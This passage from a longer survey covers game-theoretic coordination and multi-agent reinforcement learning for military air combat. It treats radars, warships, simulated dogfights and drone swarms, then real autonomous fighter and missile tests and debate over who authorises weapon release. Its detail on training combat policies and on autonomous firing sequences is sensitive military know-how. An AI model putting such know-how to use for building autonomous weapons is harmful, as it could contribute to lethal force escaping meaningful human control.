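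Yang and colleagues' interceptors presumably depend on some mixture of a common picture and watching one another, since they learn about each other by observation. Players could also coordinate by adjusting to what happened in earlier rounds. *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (2025) describes actions becoming correlated through shared experience. An earlier study of radars works out how this can happen without any correlating device.

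### Radars that divide targets by trial and error

Bogdanović, Driessen and Yarovoy (2017), in *Track selection in Multifunction Radars*, model a network of radars that follow several targets. No radar can measure every target in a single scan. The radars share their measurements, so a second measurement of a target still helps, but less than the first. They have no central controller and do not negotiate.

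In the simpler version, every radar can observe every target, receives information from every other radar and gives all targets equal weight. The radars then only have to spread out across the targets. A radar that moves from a crowded target to a neglected one improves the result for all of them, unless several radars make the same move at once and crowd the new target instead. Bogdanović and colleagues reduce this problem by having each radar switch only with a set probability (0.5 in their simulations).

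In the harder version, the radars' operators may have different priorities, and each radar may see only some of the targets and hear from only some of the other radars. Each radar's payoff then depends only on its own choices and those of the radars it hears from, as in a graphical game. A Nash equilibrium without random choices may not exist, and if each radar keeps changing its choice to improve its own result, the process may never settle. The researchers therefore use correlated equilibrium, which they reach with a procedure called regret matching.

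Whenever a radar has just used choice *s*, it calculates its regret about each alternative *s′*. This is the amount by which its average payoff would have been higher if it had used *s′* every time it used *s* in the past, or zero if the payoff would have been no higher. The radar then switches to *s′* with probability

regret ÷ μ,

where μ is a constant large enough to leave some chance of staying put.

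Suppose the two interceptors from the previous section play repeatedly. Target A is worth 3, target B is worth 2, and both earn nothing if they choose the same one. In the first round both choose A. Each would have earned 2 from B, so its regret is 2, and with μ = 8 it switches with probability 1/4. The probability that exactly one switches is 3/8. If the second switches, then in the next round the first earns 3 from A, where B would have given it nothing. Its average gain from switching falls to (2 − 3) ÷ 2 = −0.5, so its regret is now zero. The second has no regret about B either, since going back to A would mean another clash. Both keep their targets from then on, although nobody recommended one to them.

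If every player uses this rule, the frequencies of their joint choices converge to the set of correlated equilibria. This does not guarantee a good outcome, because the set includes poor equilibria, such as the one in which the two interceptors choose separately and average only 1.2 each. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, which suits radars that repeat their choice scan after scan better than an interceptor that may get only one try.

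The targets also move, so experience goes out of date. Bogdanović and colleagues therefore give recent rounds more weight, which lets the radars adapt to changes that are slow enough.

In one simulation, six radars with different interests each saw four of the five targets and measured one per scan. Regret matching beat the simpler switching method and came close to an exhaustive search that used every radar's interests. The exhaustive search has to compare 4<sup>6</sup> = 4,096 combinations, whereas with regret matching each radar considers only its own four options, 24 in total. The study measured tracking error, and its simulated targets did not try to avoid being seen.

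### Warships that coordinate their countermeasures

Ships, like radars, can share measurements without sharing decisions. In Maskery, Krishnamurthy and Regan's *Decentralized algorithms for netcentric force protection against antiship missiles* (2007), each ship combines its own sensor data with data from other ships but controls its weapons independently. In Maskery and Krishnamurthy's *Network-Enabled Missile Deflection* (2007), ships also coordinate their actions. Several ships deploy countermeasures against a known missile threat and communicate in real time to serve both their own interests and the group's.

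The model is a stochastic game, and its solution is the best stationary correlated equilibrium. Stationary means that the probabilities depend only on the current state of the attack, not on how the ships got there. This equilibrium is harder to find than one in a single-move game, where all the conditions are linear. A ship that considers disobeying must also take into account how its action affects later stages, and the value of those stages depends on the probabilities being solved for, so the conditions contain products of unknowns. Maskery and Krishnamurthy start from the Nash equilibrium that the ships would play without communicating and improve on it step by step, so the result should be no worse than that starting point.

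They found that communication improved the ships' performance, and they measured how much of it the ships needed using mutual information, the amount that one player's action reveals about another's. For the two interceptors, mutual information is 1 bit when a fair coin assigns their targets, because knowing the first interceptor's target is enough to know the second's, and 0 when they choose separately.

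The two signals for the narrow gap from the previous section fall in between. Aumann's device gives each aircraft a payoff of 5 with a mutual information of about 0.25 bits, while the best signal gives 5.25 with about 0.12 bits. More correlation therefore does not always give a better result, and a designer with a weak communication link might look for the signals that raise the payoff most per bit.

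Maskery (2007), in *Game theoretic methods for networked sensors and dynamic spectrum access*, also treats ships that cannot communicate and plan independently. The test for obedience matters for the ships that can coordinate, because they have different objectives.

### A pursuer and an evader who disagree about the wind

Correlated equilibrium can also describe enemies, although it is hard to imagine a signal they would both trust. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria for Pursuit-Evasion Games Under Lack of Common Knowledge* (Larsson, Kotsalis and Tsiotras, Georgia Institute of Technology) models a pursuer and an evader that may have different beliefs about how the world behaves. One example is a chase between two small UAVs in a wind that only one of them can measure.

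When the players hold different beliefs, the game is no longer zero-sum, because both can expect to win, as in Aumann's example from the previous section. Larsson and colleagues prove that such a game still has a Nash equilibrium, but the usual linear program can't find it, and the optimisation problem that replaces it is harder and can have several solutions. They therefore use a correlated equilibrium, which needs only a linear program for each state of the chase. Repeating the program from state to state may still end in a cycle.

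The test is a chase on a 36-square grid with obstacles. Each player moves one square at a time, and the disturbance sometimes pushes a player into the wrong square. The researchers ran 5,000 games in each of four conditions.

| Actual conditions | What the players believe | Evader escapes | Average moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | Both are right | 100% | 9 |
| Disturbance | Both are right | 22.5% | 7.7 |
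| Disturbance | The pursuer thinks there is none | 23% | 8 |
| No disturbance | The evader thinks there is one | 6% | 19.7 |

The evader's mistake hurt its results. It assumed a disturbance that did not exist, so it kept away from the obstacles and gave up the short route that had always worked. The pursuer's mistake changed the result by only half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance for 5,000 games. The pursuer probably took tighter routes, since it crashed more often (in 11.8% of games instead of 9.6%) but let the evader escape by other means less often. These results come from one small grid and one starting position, and with a different layout the pursuer's error could easily be the more harmful one.

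The method also assumes more than either player would know, because writing the linear program requires both sides' beliefs. Larsson and colleagues pick the equilibrium that maximises the players' combined expected rewards. No pursuer would take advice from an adviser with that goal, so correlated equilibrium is mainly a way to make the calculation easier here.

### Who decides, and what they share

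| | Players | Do their interests differ? | What they share | Who computes the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Interceptors on one side | They have a common task but may want the same target | What they can observe | Each interceptor chooses for itself |
| Maskery and Krishnamurthy | Ships in one group | Partly | Messages in real time | An optimisation covering all the ships |
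| Bogdanović and colleagues | Radars with no central controller | They can | Measurements, with some of the other radars | The radars together, through repeated choices |
| Larsson and colleagues | A pursuer and an evader | Completely opposed | The current positions, but not beliefs | A linear program that knows both sides' beliefs |

An air force could program its interceptors to follow the Hungarian pairing if they all had the same information, so the harder problem is reconciling their sensor data.

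Who computes the equilibrium affects what a person could check. The ships' optimisation produces a set of probabilities that an officer could examine before an attack. The radars choose separately, so their joint plan never exists in one place.

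## Teams that learn to fight in simulation

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several aircraft train together by trial and error in a simulator. Like the radars in the previous section, they repeat their choices and adjust them, but over whole fights. Researchers turned to MARL mainly because the games had become too large to solve. Target choices alone produce enormous matrices, and a real fight adds positions, many rounds and opponents that are partly out of sight. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, that game-theoretic methods adapt poorly to unfamiliar strategies.

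Pierron and Lahire add that classical methods need an explicit model of the fight, whereas a learning program needs only a simulator that it can run millions of times. Someone still has to write the simulator and decide what to reward, so the modelling problem from the matrix games moves to those two tasks. Pierron and Lahire counted 3 publications from 2017 with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title, 48 from 2023 and 38 from 2024.

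Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, describe a different motive, which is to give fighter pilots better simulated opponents to train against. Existing opponents follow hand-written rules and are predictable, and instructors have to steer much of their behaviour. An opponent that learns might take less work to build and be harder to predict. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, train agents for long-range fights with rewards and also by having them copy expert manoeuvres from a small set of demonstrations.

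### One round of training

Training repeats a short cycle. Each aircraft receives an observation, such as its own speed and the position of the nearest enemy. Its policy, a neural network, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the aircraft picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simulator then advances one step and gives each aircraft a reward. After many steps, the training program adjusts the network to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

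Most of these methods train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from the current situation. This prediction is the baseline for judging each action. Suppose the critic predicts 2 points, and the aircraft, which is equally likely to turn left or right, turns left and receives 5. The left turn did 3 points better than expected, so the program makes it more likely in similar situations. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm in these studies, limits the size of each adjustment because one good result may be luck. With a limit of 20%, the probability of turning left could rise from 0.5 to about 0.6 in one round.

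Learning is harder for a team because each aircraft's teammates are also learning, so an action that worked earlier in training may later fail. When the whole team shares a reward, it is also difficult to tell which aircraft earned it. Independent learning ignores both problems and treats teammates as part of the environment. The more common approach is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the critic uses information about the whole fight during training but each policy uses only its own aircraft's observations.

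The critic's wider view helps when an aircraft's reward depends on a partner it cannot see. Suppose interceptor 1 flies towards target A, worth 3. Half the time its unseen partner is already heading there, and interceptor 1 earns nothing. A critic limited to interceptor 1's view predicts 1.5. Interceptor 1 then seems to have done 1.5 better than expected when its partner is elsewhere and 1.5 worse when its partner is heading for A, although it flew the same way both times. A critic that sees both aircraft predicts 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so interceptor 1 gets neither credit nor blame for its partner's position.

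The aircraft do not need the critic once training ends. Ren and colleagues' method works this way, as does MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO that many air-combat methods are named after. Interceptor 1 still cannot see its partner in flight. At best, the two have learned a convention in training about who takes which target.

### Choosing the opponents

A policy also needs an opponent, and in self-play it fights copies of itself, which improve as it does. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drone pursuit, notes that policies trained against hand-written opponents often do badly against any others, a weakness that self-play avoids. But the paper also notes that policies trained by simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies, much as in the high/low game where Blue switches routes and Red follows, or forget how to beat earlier opponents.

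The usual measure of progress, a program's win rate against its training partner, may not reveal that it is getting worse against other opponents. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes two programs that trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 games, one of them won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000 it won only 21.6%, yet its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50% throughout. The paper calls the outcome a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies. That is doubtful, because an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game does at least as well on average as any opponent. Unless most of the games it didn't win were draws, this policy was far from an equilibrium.

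A common remedy is to keep a pool of opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several kinds. Fictitious play trains against an average of past policies. The league behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, contains main agents and "exploiters", which train to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The paper's own program uses plain self-play for a simpler strategy game, so a league is not always necessary.

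A league can also give a misleading ranking. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a paper on a card game, one training recipe did best against each of four outside opponents but finished near the bottom in a playoff among the league's own agents. The difference arose because agents trained with that recipe had played more than half of their final training games against fixed opponents.

### Three flying skills and a commander

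*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) combines most of these ideas. The researchers work at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA and at armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Their simulated teams mix F-16s with older A-4s and fight at close range using only cannon.

The method splits each aircraft's decisions into two levels. The lower level has three flying policies: "engage" is for getting behind an enemy, "attack" for destroying it, and "defend" for keeping away from it. At the upper level, a commander policy selects one of them to use for up to 15 steps at a time. Each of the two aircraft types has its own policies, for a total of six flying policies and two commanders.

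The flying policies train first, one against one, in four stages:

1. The opponent flies towards random points.
2. The opponent pursues the learner and shoots.
3. The learner fights itself.
4. In what the researchers call league play, each fight draws an opponent at random from the policies that finished stage three.

After stage four, the F-16's attack policy won 64% of fights against its stage-three version and lost 15%. The A-4's attack policy won 56% and lost 19%. The commanders then train in three-against-three fights, with the flying policies frozen.

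Despite its name, the commander is a policy that each aircraft uses separately. It receives data on that aircraft, its two closest opponents and its nearest teammate. The flying policies receive data only on their own aircraft and the nearest enemy, so nothing assigns targets as the matrix games do. Any teamwork has to come from when each aircraft attacks, positions itself or withdraws.

The researchers tested the trained teams in 1,000 fights of each size, against a single network that trained without the hierarchy but could see everything.

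| Aircraft on each side | Hierarchy wins | Hierarchy loses | Single network wins | Single network loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 7% | 0% | 98% |
| 5 | 87% | 9% | 0% | 95% |
| 10 | 83% | 11% | 0% | 94% |

The commanders never trained in fights larger than three against three, so the small drop in win rate is notable. But the enemies in these tests used the same kinds of flying policies and chose among them at random, attacking with probability 0.7, engaging with 0.2 and defending with 0.1. The win rate therefore measures how much better the learned commander is than random choice with those probabilities. In the smallest fights, the commander attacked 76% of the time, engaged 20% and defended 4%, which is close to the enemy's mix, so its advantage must come largely from choosing the right moment for each. An enemy that chooses at random also cannot detect and exploit the commander's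 habits.

The contribution of each part of the training is harder to determine. An ablation removes one component at a time and measures the drop in performance. Selmonaj and colleagues do not ablate the training stages or league play, and argue that the single network already shows what happens without them. But that network also lacks the hierarchy and the pre-trained flying skills, and it faced strong opponents from the start. Its failure shows that the components help in combination, but provides little evidence about any one of them.

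They also compared two learning algorithms for the commander, their own adaptation and MAPPO. Their adaptation won 90%, 87% and 83% of fights in three comparisons, while MAPPO won 88%, 82% and 80%. With 1,000 fights per figure, chance could account for the first and last gaps. They acknowledge that the frozen flying policies may adapt badly to new situations and that nobody has yet tested the method with long-range weapons.

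### Win rates without a common scale

Two methods from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have similar reported win rates in long-range fights between pairs of aircraft. Li and colleagues' ACE-MAPPO adds an evolutionary search to MAPPO. Every 20 training fights, the program makes five slightly altered copies of the policy, tests each in ten fights, and blends the best copy into the policy if it is clearly better. It also reuses recordings of the most instructive fights.

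ACE-MAPPO's opponent pool starts with a rule-based agent that the laboratory had already built. Once the learner beats this agent more than half the time, copies of the learner join the pool, and the program favours opponents near a target difficulty that rises over time. It measures difficulty by how often an opponent beats the rule-based agent. This assumes that an opponent that beats the rule-based agent more often is also harder for the learner, which may not be true in a game where every strategy has a counter.

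The win rate settled at about 0.9. A variant trained without the changing pool of opponents also reached a high win rate, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to its one opponent. The 0.9 may partly reflect overfitting too, since it was measured against opponents from the training pool. ACE-MAPPO also came out ahead in 1,000 fights against each of several other learning methods, which is better evidence.

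*DRG-MAPPO* gives its two aircraft the roles of leader and supporter. A high-level policy assigns the roles and holds them for a fixed interval so that the aircraft do not keep swapping, and a low-level policy chooses manoeuvres to suit the role. The paper reports tactics that training did not directly reward, including both aircraft converging on one enemy. These tactics were not entirely spontaneous, because a side task trains the network to predict which enemy a hand-written rule would pick, and the rule favours enemies that a friendly missile is already following.

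The paper also says that each aircraft acts only on local information. In its equations, however, the network that chooses actions receives a summary of the global state and of the whole team's observations. If the software follows the equations, the aircraft would still need a working data link, or a perfect picture of the fight, after training.

The 87% win rate in the paper's summary is a peak from training. DRG-MAPPO's win rate averaged 69.9% in a tournament among the trained methods, with 200 fights per pair.

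| | Fight | Opponents | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selmonaj and colleagues | 3 to 10 a side, close range | The method's own kinds of flying policies, chosen at random | 83% to 90% after training |
| Li and colleagues (ACE-MAPPO) | 2 a side, long range | A rule-based agent and earlier copies of the learner | About 90%, averaged over recent training fights |
| *DRG-MAPPO* | 2 a side, long range | Training opponents, then other learning methods | 87% at the peak of training, 69.9% in the tournament |

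These figures are not a basis for ranking the methods, because each depends on the opponent. ACE-MAPPO and DRG-MAPPO would have been easy to compare, since they come from overlapping groups of researchers and use almost the same simulated scenario. The DRG-MAPPO paper cites ACE-MAPPO, the earlier method, but does not include it in its tournament.

An open simulator with fixed opponents could supply a common scale for comparing results. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) offers one for long-range fights. The learned policy outputs a heading, an altitude, a speed and whether to fire. The simulator picks the target and the weapon, and a controller written for each type of aircraft does the flying. In one-on-one tests against a fixed rule-based opponent, a policy trained only on the F-16 won 52.8% of its fights in that aircraft, 80.1% in an F-22 and 22.0% in an F/A-18. Because changing the aircraft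 can move a win rate by 58 points, win rates from different simulators can't be meaningfully compared.

Sun and Tan trained two team-learning algorithms once each in two-against-two fights, and say the results are not enough to rank them. Two runs of the same algorithm can produce very different results if they begin from different random starting points.

### What a trained enemy could gain

Unlike a win rate, which depends on the opponents chosen for the test, exploitability measures worst-case performance. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it for two-player zero-sum games as the average of the two sides' shortfalls. A side's shortfall is the value of the game minus what that side's strategy earns against the best possible reply. Exploitability is zero only at a Nash equilibrium.

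The high/low game is worth 0.44 to Blue. If Blue always attacks high and Red always defends high, Red is already playing its best reply, and Blue earns 0.2, which is 0.24 less than the game's value. Blue's best reply to Red is to attack low and earn 0.6, so Red's shortfall is 0.16. The two shortfalls add up to 0.40, and the exploitability is half of that, 0.20. The sum also equals the difference between Blue's payoffs under the two best replies, 0.6 − 0.2, so it can be calculated without knowing the game's value.

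In large games, the best reply is too hard to compute exactly. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, and impossible for one with about 10<sup>160</sup>. They propose estimating exploitability with the test described earlier, in which an opponent trains to beat a frozen policy. The result is a lower bound on exploitability. A win proves that the policy has a weakness, but a loss does not rule one out, because the opponent may have trained badly.

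Ordinary matches can understate an agent's weaknesses. In a small poker game, a learned agent lost an average of 0.72 a game to a strong program. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit the agent, and it won about 2.2 a game, averaged over the two seats. A perfect opponent would have won about 2.4. They also trained an opponent that could exploit their own version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess and Go.

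Training against a varied population does not necessarily close these gaps. In a two-player test in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploiters beat agents trained by independent learning 96% of the time when playing one side and 91% when playing the other. Against agents trained by a population method, they won 97% and 88%. The paper concludes that population and league methods can help, but the exploiters' win rates in this test were nearly the same against both kinds of agent.

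Exploitability does not distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training the exploiter needed. In air combat, a weakness that takes millions of practice fights to find may be harmless against an enemy meeting the policy for the first time, but not against one that has captured a copy of the software and can practice against it.

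The papers on the three team methods above report no exploitability tests. Their tournaments and test fights use opponents that were not trained against the finished policy.

### Training against a mixture

The best-known way to build policies that are hard to exploit is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. It is the double oracle algorithm from the matrix games, with a whole trained policy in place of each row and column:

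1. Start with one or a few policies for each side.
2. Simulate fights between every pair of opposing policies and record the average results in a table.
3. Solve the table as a small game, which gives each side a mixture of its policies.
4. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
5. Add the new policies and return to step 2.

Changing the mixture in step 3 gives several older methods. With all the weight on the newest finished policy, training is always against the latest opponent. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from a Nash equilibrium of the table give the double oracle method.

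In the high/low game, a Red policy that trains only against Blue's latest policy of attacking low learns to defend low, and then loses to Blue's older high attack. If Blue's population plays its equilibrium mixture of 40% high and 60% low, Red's expected payoff is the same whichever route it guards, so more training can't improve it and the process can stop.

The stopping point is less reliable with neural networks. Step 4 finds only an approximate best reply, so training can stall while a better reply exists, as neighbourhood search could in the target-assignment games. The table also contains sampling errors. With ten simulated fights per cell, a policy with a true win rate of 50% will appear to win 20% or less, or 80% or more, about 11% of the time.

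The computation required is another obstacle. Eight policies on each side make 64 pairings, and a ninth on each side adds 17 more. Simulating games between these policies is the method's main computational burden, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) tries to remove it. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) adapts PSRO to a chase between small drones, which takes much less computation to simulate than a team fight. Pierron and Lahire's table of 22 studies of learning for air combat lists self-play for eight and PSRO for none.

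Another reason Lanctot and colleagues trained against mixtures is that policies that learn side by side can adapt so closely to each other that they perform badly with teammates or opponents from a different training run. The effect was worse when each agent saw less of the game. An air force that updated the software in half of a formation might have the same problem.

### A swarm, failing links and a withdrawn result

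Jiang (2026, *UC-PSRO*) tried PSRO on a simulated drone swarm and published what went wrong. Jiang works alone at a small company, Appsofa, and took the problem from a public US Air Force call for proposals. All the quantities in the simulation are invented. Blue drones try to get past air defences, interceptors and jammers to reach a defended objective, so only part of the fight is air-to-air.

The method adds two things to PSRO. The first is the commander's intent, a set of weights for the mission, survival, enemy losses, time and risk. Training draws new weights for every fight, so that a commander could change them later without retraining. In the matrix games, the designers chose the weights. The second is a curriculum of worsening communications, in which the chance that any link between two drones drops out rises from 0 to 0.6 during training.

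Jiang measured how often 25 drones completed the mission, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | All links working | 75% of links lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller, no learning | 100% | 100% |
| Learning against a scripted enemy | 27% | 35% |
| The same, with links failing during training | 35% | 62% |
| Full method, with PSRO and variable weights | 0% | 1% |

The simplest method performed best. Among the learned methods, training with failing links helped most, and drones trained this way did better as more links failed. Jiang suggests that they learn to commit to a course without waiting for teammates, but has not tested this. The simulated drones are also given the current failure rate, which a real drone would have to estimate. The results vary widely as well. In a second set of five runs, the failing-links method scored 71% and 89%, compared with 35% and 62% in the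 first set. The full method scored zero throughout.

PSRO learns more slowly, but its policies were supposed to be harder to exploit. An early test seemed to confirm this, as the policy from self-play was ten times as exploitable. Jiang then found that the reward was flawed. It penalised drones for being anywhere the enemy could detect them, even if nothing could hit them there, and it gave too little for finishing the mission. The drones' observations also left out the objective's location. Under every learned policy, the drones ended up hovering at a safe distance, so the tenfold gap reflected small differences in how they avoided danger.

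Jiang corrected the reward, gave the drones the objective's position, lowered the share of drones that had to arrive together, and ran the test again. An opponent trained against the PSRO policy now earned an average of 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.31. An opponent trained against the policy that had learned from a scripted enemy earned −0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.08. Lower is better for Blue, so PSRO did slightly worse, though the difference is well within the noise. Jiang withdrew the claim and reported the new figures, which may still understate how exploitable both policies are because the opponents trained only briefly.

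Exploitability is calculated from the payoffs as given, so a policy can score well on it while doing nothing useful. In this case the warning came from a simpler measure, the success rate, which was exactly zero in every run and under every condition. That pointed to a fault in the set-up that more training would not fix.

Jiang also trained the full method with 200 drones, which took about five hours on one consumer graphics card. That run measured speed and gives no evidence that 200 drones would complete the mission. Teams of 25 almost never completed it.

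### What the simulators leave out

Half of the 22 studies in Pierron and Lahire's survey model no radar, and only ten cover fights between teams. Many of the fights are between equal numbers of identical aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues mix two types, but both sides get the same number of aircraft and the same choice of types. A policy trained only against equal numbers of identical aircraft has had no practice against a larger or faster force, the opponent a real air force would worry about most.

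Team methods are largely untested on real aircraft, although learned pilots have flown real aircraft one at a time. The F-16 policy in BVR Sim gives a rough idea of how much performance could drop when a policy flies an aircraft that behaves differently from the one it trained on. In four aircraft types it had never flown, the policy won an average of 45.5% of its fights when the controllers were adjusted to each type, but only 13.2% when they kept the F-16's settings. With those settings, it won none in the F-22. These tests were also simulated, so the researchers knew exactly how each aircraft would respond.

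Outsiders can check little of this work. Only six of the 22 studies in the survey have open code. Several others use WUKONG, a closed simulator with detailed radar and missile models, so other researchers cannot rerun the simulated fights or tell how much a result depends on the simulator's assumptions.

Computing time makes all of these gaps harder to close. One team needed nearly a month to train its flying policies, and its speed was limited by the processors simulating the flight rather than the hardware doing the learning. More aircraft and better sensors would slow the simulation further. An exploitability test needs at least one more training run for each policy it examines, so a group that already waits weeks for results has a reason to skip it.

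## From simulated dogfights to uncrewed aircraft flying as a team

The team policies in the previous section have controlled aircraft only in simulators. Software has flown real fighters in mock combat since 2022, but at first it flew one aircraft at a time, at close range.

### A contest in a simulator, then an F-16

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Eight teams had written programs for a simulated gunfight between two F-16s. Heron Systems, a small company, won with an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent then won all five rounds against an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

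An evenly matched pilot would lose all five rounds only about 3% of the time, so the agent was probably the better fighter under the contest's rules, but those rules suited it. The simulator always gave it its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does. The agent also took head-on gun shots, which air forces forbid in training because the aircraft might collide. The agent lost one round if it collided, while a pilot trained to avoid collisions considers them much worse, so the two players had different payoffs. Five rounds also gave the pilot little time to look for weaknesses in the agent, as an exploitability test would.

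DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme then moved such agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the programme changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 at close range, with simulated weapons, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard could switch the software off, but DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the fights. It did not say which aircraft won. The tests mainly examined whether a learning program could fight without breaking the safety rules that the AlphaDogfight winner had been free to ignore.

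Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in May 2024. He said afterwards that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, according to the Associated Press. The Air Force has since taken a different position on its uncrewed fighters.

### Long range over Sweden

Saab, the Swedish aircraft maker, and Helsing, a German defence company, tested an agent in the long-range setting that most of the team models describe. Helsing's agent, Centaur, flew a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. It faced simulated opponents at first and a real Gripen D on the last flight. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft into position and signalled the pilot when to fire, though the pilot fired no real missile.

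The 1989 advisory program of Shinar and colleagues also showed a pilot when to fire, but the pilot flew the aircraft and could ignore the advice. In the Gripen, the software also flew the aircraft, so the pilot's only remaining combat decision was whether to act on a signal from the system that had set up the shot. Centaur fought a single opponent without a teammate, so the flights did not test coordination.

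### The first missiles fired at real targets

Two uncrewed aircraft shot down target drones with radar-guided missiles in late 2025. Baykar, a Turkish drone maker, announced on 30 November that its jet-powered Kızılelma had found a target with its own radar and destroyed it with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile. Crewed F-16s flew alongside Kızılelma. It is unclear who authorised the launch, but operators normally supervise the aircraft from a ground station, so one of them presumably did.

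The Australian case is clearer. On 8 December an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, flew with a crewed F/A-18F fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft. According to Boeing, the fighter found and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorisation from an operator aboard the E-7A, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile.

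Celli and Gatti's second small game also has one teammate who sees and another who acts. The Australian version adds a third role, an aircraft that authorises the shot but neither finds the target nor fires. The shot therefore needs two links, one for the target data and one for the authorisation. If each worked nine times in ten, independently of the other, the shot would go ahead 81% of the time. An enemy could prevent it by jamming whichever link was weaker.

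Neither target drone was flown to win, so these tests evaluated sensors, data links and missiles more than tactics. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* that the MQ-28 has since flown with an F-15EX fighter in a 2026 exercise.

### The American programme takes shape

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is much larger. The Air Force announced the first flights of General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed at the end of October. It has now ordered both types for production and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). A third type, Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, had made its first fully autonomous flight by early October 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes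 first fully autonomous flight*).

"Fully autonomous" can mean less than it seems to. NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command, used the phrase for a test in which an aircraft carried out a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. It meant that nobody was steering the aircraft, not that the aircraft chose whom to fight. The Air Force calls CCAs "semi-autonomous".

In the Navy test, in December 2025, the American company Shield AI's Hivemind program flew two BQM-177As, small jets that the Navy normally uses as targets. Shield AI (2026) describes an exercise that mixed live and virtual elements. Two months later Hivemind made its first flight in a YFQ-44A. It completed every test point, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), but the company is judging its own product, and a first flight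 like this mainly checks that the software and the aircraft work together.

Hivemind can move between aircraft because the Air Force buys the software that runs the mission separately from the aircraft. A common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, connects the two. Shield AI won a production contract in June 2026 and says the arrangement lets the Air Force upgrade the software without redesigning the aircraft. Even with a common standard, tactics that suit one aircraft may not suit another, as Sun and Tan found when they moved their simulated F-16 policy to other types.

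In spring 2026 the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit tried out tactics with the YFQ-44A in an exercise in California. The U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026) describes this as a move towards letting operators experiment sooner. The YFQ-44A flew beside an F-35A in July, and the YFQ-42A has also flown with crewed fighters, but those fighters did not control the drones.

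### A missile with no real target

In July 2026, a YFQ-44A flying over the Mojave Desert fired a real AIM-120 at a target that existed only as data, the U.S. Air Force reports in *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Earlier tests had used dummy weapons to check how the aircraft handled and a simulated environment to check that it carried out an operator's commands exactly. The July shot could show that the chain from command to launch worked, but not whether the missile would have hit an enemy that was trying to escape.

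The Air Force says that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release one. In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees major weapon programmes, says that CCAs can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Whether these two claims are consistent depends on what counts as a parameter, which the Air Force has not published.

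If the pilot names a target and orders an immediate launch, the software only carries out the steps. If the pilot names a target and a minimum chance of hitting it, the software decides when to fire, as in the duel game. The pilot has still chosen to attack that target, so this could just about count as a human decision to release the weapon. If the pilot only marked out an area and the software could fire at any hostile aircraft inside it, the software would be choosing the target too, and it would be hard to argue that a person had decided on each release.

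By early December the YFQ-42 had also fired an AIM-120, from its internal weapons bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). Under the Air Force's stated rule, a human operator also made the decision to fire.

### Orders from an F-22

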